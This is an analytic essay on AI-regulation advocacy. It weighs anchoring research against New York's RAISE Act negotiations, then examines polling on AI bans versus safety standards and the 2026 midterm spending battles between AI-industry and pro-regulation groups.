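If advocates have to accept a federal bar on state rules, how much harm it does will depend on its details. A bar limited to the duties that federal law imposes would leave states free to act on everything else. An expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject, as it did with cigarettes in 1969. And if the bar lapsed whenever a court or a president suspended the federal duties, companies could not end up shielded from state rules with no federal rules to follow.

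## Whether a high opening demand wins a stronger bill

Advocates who expect legislators to cut their bill might ask for more than they hope to get, so that the compromise ends up where they wanted it. The same people make a large request and then settle for less, rather than relying on another group's campaign for a ban to make a reporting bill look reasonable. The tactic depends on anchoring, the tendency of the first number in a negotiation to pull the outcome toward it.

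### First offers in a sale

In 2001 the psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler reported three experiments on price negotiations, in which the side that made the first offer tended to get the better deal. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information at odds with that offer, such as its own target price. Lobbyists for AI companies give legislators plenty of such information.

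Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average first mover ahead of about 66% of those who moved second. The gap between ambitious and moderate first offers was larger, at 1.14 standard deviations, which puts the average negotiator who made an ambitious offer ahead of about 87% of those who made a moderate one.

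These figures leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, which ambitious offers made more common. The effect was 0.42 standard deviations, based on only seven studies. By a standard conversion, that roughly doubles the odds of a breakdown. If one moderate offer in ten failed, about two ambitious offers in ten would. In the researchers' own experiments, this happened mainly because ambitious offers made people angry. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012), by Martin Schweinsberg and three colleagues, had already found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended people and led them to walk away.

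Petrowsky and colleagues also found that first offers had less effect when people negotiated over several issues at once. The negotiations they studied covered 1.6 issues on average and never more than eight. An AI bill contains dozens of definitions, thresholds and duties, so anchoring would probably be weaker there than in a negotiation over the price of a house.

### Asking for too much, then for less

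In the related door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a request large enough to be sure of a refusal, then asks for what they really want. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Nobody agreed. When the same person then asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, half said yes, compared with about 17% of students asked only about the zoo. The usual explanation is that people feel obliged to answer a concession with one of their own.

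The result has held up better than many from that period. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021) and found similar rates of agreement. But according to the University at Buffalo, Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique gets people to promise money far more reliably than it gets them to give it. A legislator might likewise sound sympathetic in a meeting and then vote against the bill.

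In another of the 1975 experiments, the advantage vanished when a different person made the smaller request, presumably because that person had conceded nothing. In AI advocacy, ControlAI asks for a ban and Encode asks for reporting rules, so a legislator who has turned ControlAI away has no reason to feel that she owes Encode a favour. The technique could work only for a group that made the large request itself and then visibly scaled it back.

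### Why a legislature is different

In a sale, each side controls its own offers, and usually both want a deal. Legislators, however, can choose to do nothing and leave existing law in place. A bill also has to get past committees, two chambers and a governor, and many people along the way can stop it. Advocates do not vote on the bill or control its text, so a sponsor or governor can drop the clause they most want without asking them.

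Romer and Rosenthal's *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (1978) models much of this. An agenda setter writes a proposal, and everyone else can only accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose a scale measures how strict AI law is, with existing law at 0, and the legislator with the deciding vote prefers 3. She dislikes a bill that is too strict as much as one that is too weak by the same amount, so she will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is.

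A setter who wants 10 will propose 6, or slightly less, and win. A setter who wants 4 will propose 4, and one who wants 1 will propose 1. The advocates' opening demand does not change any of these results.

On this model, an opening demand can help only by changing what the deciding legislator wants or what the setter chooses to propose. If a call for audits convinces her that AI is more dangerous than she thought, her ideal might rise from 3 to 4, and she would then accept anything up to 8. Inflating the demand is a poor way to persuade her, because legislators who expect advocates to exaggerate will learn little from it. A high demand is more likely to influence the setter. A sponsor who had planned a bill at 4 might write one at 5 after meeting people who want 10. That would be anchoring, but during drafting, before opponents started bargaining.

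The model also implies that a small first step can make a stricter law harder to pass. Suppose a state passes a modest law at 2. If the deciding legislator still wants 3, she will now reject any bill above 4, though she would have accepted 6 before the law passed. The first law helps advocates pass something stricter than 6 only if experience with it raises her ideal above 4. Levin's ratchet depends on something like that happening.

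A simpler view of bargaining favours high demands. If legislators always split the difference between the demand and 0, asking for 10 yields 5 and asking for 5 yields 2.5. The higher demand then does better unless it cuts the chance of a hearing by more than half. For example, if advocates who ask for 5 get a hearing 80% of the time, they get 2 on average, and advocates who ask for 10 need a hearing only 40% of the time to do as well. Ambitious offers raised the odds of a breakdown in the negotiation studies, but with the figures used earlier, this would cut the share of negotiations that reach a deal only from 90% to about 81%, a fall of much less than half.

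This sum ignores the limit on what legislators will accept, so it implies that a demand for 100 would produce a law at 50. If the deciding legislator rejects anything above 6, a demand for 12 produces a law at 6, but a demand for 14 produces a bill at 7, which fails and leaves the law at 0. Advocates rarely know where the limit is, so a larger demand makes them more likely to end up with nothing.

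### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's RAISE Act is a useful case because the legislature published each version. Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced it on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version later that month. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, Bores was inspired by SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows that the first text required safety plans, incident reports and yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers, and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

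According to Open States, legislators amended the bill twice in early June and passed it on 12 June. By then they had removed the audits and the whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that people had raised concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already protected most of what the whistleblower section would have.

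The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before it passed, according to Mowshowitz in *RTFB*, but no public record ties the memo to a particular cut. The June text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what someone else did with its model. In March, a developer could be held responsible if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be foreseeable and preventable with better precautions.

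In New York, bargaining over a bill often continues after it passes. The governor can agree to sign it on condition that legislators pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven. Companies that had lost in the legislature therefore had another chance to seek changes.

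Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also lobbied on the bill. Dayen reports in The American Prospect that the venture capitalist Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. The bill's supporters held one too, and her office said that donations had no effect on her decisions.

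In December Hochul crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with a near copy of California's SB 53. Sources cited in Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that this went further than Tech:NYC had asked. Legislators refused a straight copy, and for a few days a veto looked likely, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The two sides then reached a deal, and Hochul signed the June text on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

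| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Deal of December 2025 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None | Critics of their cost and effectiveness |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None | Bores's office thought it mostly duplicated existing law |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the cost of training computing; 15% for repeat offences | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $3 million | The governor, for the December cut |
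| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Release forbidden | Release forbidden | No ban; companies publish summaries of their risk assessments | The governor |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on training computing | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The governor |
| Small models trained to imitate frontier models | Included | Included if the computing cost over $5 million | Left out of the definition | The governor |
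| Incidents to report | Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Same, plus any known critical harm | Mostly incidents that cause actual harm | The governor |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | The governor wanted 15 days |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as the gravest harm | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 | The governor's Californian text |

The last row shows one place where copying California made the bill stricter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes another, a duty to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Before Hochul decided, an advocate's *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* pointed out California's lower casualty threshold and argued that the bill legislators had passed was not uniformly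 better than SB 53.

The legislators also won several things that Hochul's rewrite had lacked. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the text published by the New York State Legislature requires the largest developers to fund the office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department also has broad power to write new rules, which California's agency lacks. That power could eventually matter more than the size of the fines, because the department could demand further reports without a new act.

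Without the changes to incident reporting, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The June text treated a critical failure of a developer's controls as an incident if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm, and it would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The replacement uses California's narrower definition and does not take effect until January 2027.

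### An anchor or lost ground

The final fines were at or near Hochul's first offer, which suggests that the sponsors' high figures did not act as an anchor. The legislature had voted for maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, and Hochul proposed a maximum of $1 million for any violation. The deal set $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, the latter about 7% of the way from her offer to the legislature's figure. Splitting the difference would have given $5.5 million and $15.5 million.

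On the reporting deadline, however, legislators got exactly what they asked for. The two sides seem to have traded one provision for another instead of compromising on each. This fits the finding that first offers matter less when the parties are negotiating many issues.

New York's sponsors didn't gain much from going first either. They published detailed safety rules before California did, but ended up with mostly Californian text. When Bores introduced his bill, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing, and Wiener added the safety reporting rules later. The anchor in December, if there was one, was SB 53. Newsom had already signed it, companies were preparing to comply, and Hochul could copy it. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC welcomed the result as a step toward consistent rules across states.

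The agenda-setter model explains the outcome better. By December Hochul was in effect writing the bill, and if legislators rejected her version she could veto theirs. The status quo was no longer 0, because California's SB 53 was about to bind the same companies. If SB 53 stands at 2 and Hochul's ideal was 2.5, she would have vetoed anything above 3. The June bill, at perhaps 6, had no chance as written, and starting from 10 would not have helped the sponsors. Legislators who wanted much more would still have preferred 2.5 to no new law.

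These numbers are invented, but they predict a law slightly stronger than California's, which is what New York got. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful" and stress how similar the laws are. Bores described the deal more favourably and said it had proved that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

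The simple model doesn't explain why Hochul improved her offer after legislators rejected it. A veto would have left her without a law to show for months of negotiation, so she presumably had something to lose too. If so, the legislators gained more by holding out at the end than by asking for a lot at the beginning. Their earlier bill still helped because it gave them specific provisions to insist on, such as the 72-hour deadline, which had been in every version since March. That is a reason to include provisions that advocates really want, but it doesn't show that adding others just to give them up would have helped.

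The RAISE Act can't show whether deliberate exaggeration works, because its sponsors don't seem to have tried it. Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft in about October 2024 and another that December, and that some had responded in detail. The text he introduced in March was therefore not his first offer, and he may already have removed whatever the companies disliked most.

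Proposals to require audits failed in New York and California in 2025, but Illinois adopted a requirement the next year, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. In the agenda-setter model, that alarm may have made the deciding legislators want a stronger bill, which no opening demand in New York had done.

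## Whether the public wants more than policymakers assume

Legislators may also want a stronger bill if they think voters do. Many advocates of strict AI laws believe that voters already agree with them and that politicians haven't noticed. Their position combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the public supports strong measures, that policymakers underestimate this support, and that this support would change how people vote.

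### How the answer changes with the question

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Asked to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. So at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

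Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% must have both agreed with that and picked standards over the ban. These answers are compatible, since the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, not just superhuman ones. People also tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative. The standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so voters may have expected the same protection without a ban. However, a condition that no company could meet would amount to a ban, as with strict licensing.

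Other pollsters who offered a middle option got similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, gave people four options for what American companies should do. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

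Questions about a single proposal produce larger figures. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports support for a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, a combined 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that nobody should do so until it was proven safe and controllable. Results also varied in 2023, when about 60% supported the six-month pause in YouGov's polling but 51% did in a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities.

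Support for safety rules holds up when pollsters mention a tradeoff. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. But these questions asked about rules, and a ban would involve a larger tradeoff. The treaty that most supporters of a ban want could also attract less support. Only 55% of the AI Policy Institute's sample supported coordinating with allies on standards, and a treaty on superintelligence would also need China's participation.

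| Survey | What people could support | Alternative | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Opposing them | 86% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Disagreeing | 82% | 8% |
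| Same survey | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Same survey | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Some of these sponsors have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence and emphasises a figure that supports the case for a ban. The AI Policy Institute, which aims to turn public concern about AI into policy, concludes that voters want safeguards rather than a ban. Change Research mostly works for Democrats and progressive groups. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants America to stay ahead of China, so it had no obvious reason to look for evidence that the public prefers safety to speed.

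Pollsters with less at stake also find strong support for regulation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Fox News found in May 2026 that 77% of registered voters considered federal action extremely or very urgent. Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. The share was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in October (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that even younger adults' views of the pace tilt negative. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might support anything from incident reports to a ban.

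The public's reasons also differ from those of many campaigners. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% more about autonomous AI agents. People who worry more about misuse might prefer rules against it to a ban on superintelligence.

### What politicians think voters want

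Politicians misjudge their constituents on other subjects. In 2018 the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron published surveys in which 3,765 American state politicians estimated opinion in their districts on nine issues in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties thought voters were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made larger errors. In an earlier paper based on the 2012 survey, the same researchers found that conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

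In a 2019 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among congressional staff. They asked 101 senior aides to estimate their constituents' views on five issues. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks for gun buyers, yet 92% of the aides underestimated support in their own state or district. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. Aides also tended to assume that their constituents agreed with them.

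No one seems to have published a study asking legislators or their staff to estimate constituents' views on AI, so the part of the claim about what policymakers assume rests on analogy. The analogy is reasonable where officials hear mostly from industry, as British ministers do. The parliamentary insiders who told ControlAI that nobody would sign its statement were also wrong, but they misjudged other politicians, not voters.

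Legislators' misjudgments of public opinion are also harder to measure on AI than on guns, because opinion on AI is less settled. A legislator who guessed that 40% of her constituents wanted a ban would be far too low according to one of the AI Policy Institute's questions and far too high according to the other. To measure her error, researchers would have to ask her about the exact wording that voters had answered.

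If legislators are underestimating support, sending them polls may not help much. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. But in an older experiment in New Mexico by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, legislators who received survey results from their own districts were more likely to vote in line with them on a spending proposal.

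By autumn 2026 many American politicians had noticed the public mood about AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its public messaging guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning about extinction.

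### How many people vote on AI

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. According to Hashim and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem, though that was more than chose education.

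AI appeared to matter far more in a November exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The difference arises largely because voters could name only one top issue in October, but could call several things major factors in the exit poll. As Hiscott and Hendrycks point out, more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI and data centers. The 56% figure also combines AI with data centers, which people may oppose because of electricity bills.

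A small group can still matter if its members vote on one issue. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Public First network of political committees, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but have enough committed supporters to swing elections. Those movements spent decades organising such voters. No one knows how many Americans would abandon their party over AI.

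### What the midterms tested

Voters had their most direct say on AI in November 2026, on the issue of data centers. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated Texas's Republican governor after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) describes similarly hard-line platforms among the Democrats who won in Ohio and Georgia.

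These results show that a candidate can demand a complete halt to something and win, even in a state that Republicans have long governed, but not that the demand won the votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The congressional races are harder to interpret because Democrats did well almost everywhere, flipping more than 40 House seats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If most Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, most of the losers would be too.

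AI-funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

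Gage puts spending up to 6 November at $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation. The table gives her account of the general election.

| Group | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | Lost all three of the competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First, Democrats | Stronger safeguards | All four named candidates won, including Scott Wiener |
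| Public First, Republicans | Stronger safeguards | Four of the five named candidates lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Defeating candidates close to the AI industry | All 11 targets lost, counting the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice |

The candidates' party explains these results better than their positions on AI policy. Public First backed Democrats and Republicans who favoured safeguards, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it backed lost to the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Nearly all of the 11 defeated targets were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

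The campaigns often didn't test an AI message. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most of the groups' advertising discussed health care, the cost of living and corruption. A voter who saw it might not have known that AI companies had paid for it. Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, declared on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that "the pro-human movement is winning". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes more cautiously that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

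### The Bores race

Alex Bores, who introduced the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

The result was a poor test of whether voters support AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same act and also campaigned on AI safety. It also doesn't show that industry spending can defeat a candidate who supports regulation, since Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin's group had campaigned for the RAISE Act, and spending in support of Bores may have helped him as much as the backlash did.

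The spending may still have affected other politicians. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores feared it would deter legislators elsewhere from regulating AI. Someone thinking of sponsoring a bill might notice the $8.1 million more than the narrow margin. But sponsoring an AI bill doesn't necessarily end a career in either party. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress that autumn. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Encode AI.

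### What popularity can do for each demand

Public opinion is not the main obstacle to moderate demands. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Background checks on gun buyers are even more popular, yet Congress has never required them for every sale. When few people base their vote on an issue, a legislator can disregard the majority with little electoral risk, and a donor who cares intensely may matter more. A few thousand voters in a close district who would switch their vote over a reporting law would therefore help it more than another poll showing 80% support.

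Because AI is a low priority for most voters, few will reward a politician for supporting a ban, but few will punish her either, which may be part of why more than 70 British politicians could back Sobel's bill. A ban's greater weakness is that opponents can offer safety standards, which most voters prefer. If moderates win a law setting such standards, the alternative to a ban will no longer be "no regulation", and support for a ban could be closer to 21% than 63%. Campaigners would then have to persuade people that the standards were inadequate, which is harder than persuading them that AI is dangerous, though a serious accident under the new law might convince them.

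Opposition to data centers offers ban campaigners a larger group of motivated voters, but those voters may want something different. A governor who stops construction and lowers electricity bills could satisfy them without doing anything about superintelligence. The Democrats who won don't agree on AI policy either, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

The demand that best fits the polls is a staged one, which lets companies proceed once they meet a condition. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans want companies to wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. But a law would need someone to decide when that condition was met, and voters who accept the condition might still reject whoever was chosen to judge it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies,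 and AP-NORC found little confidence in either party's handling of AI.
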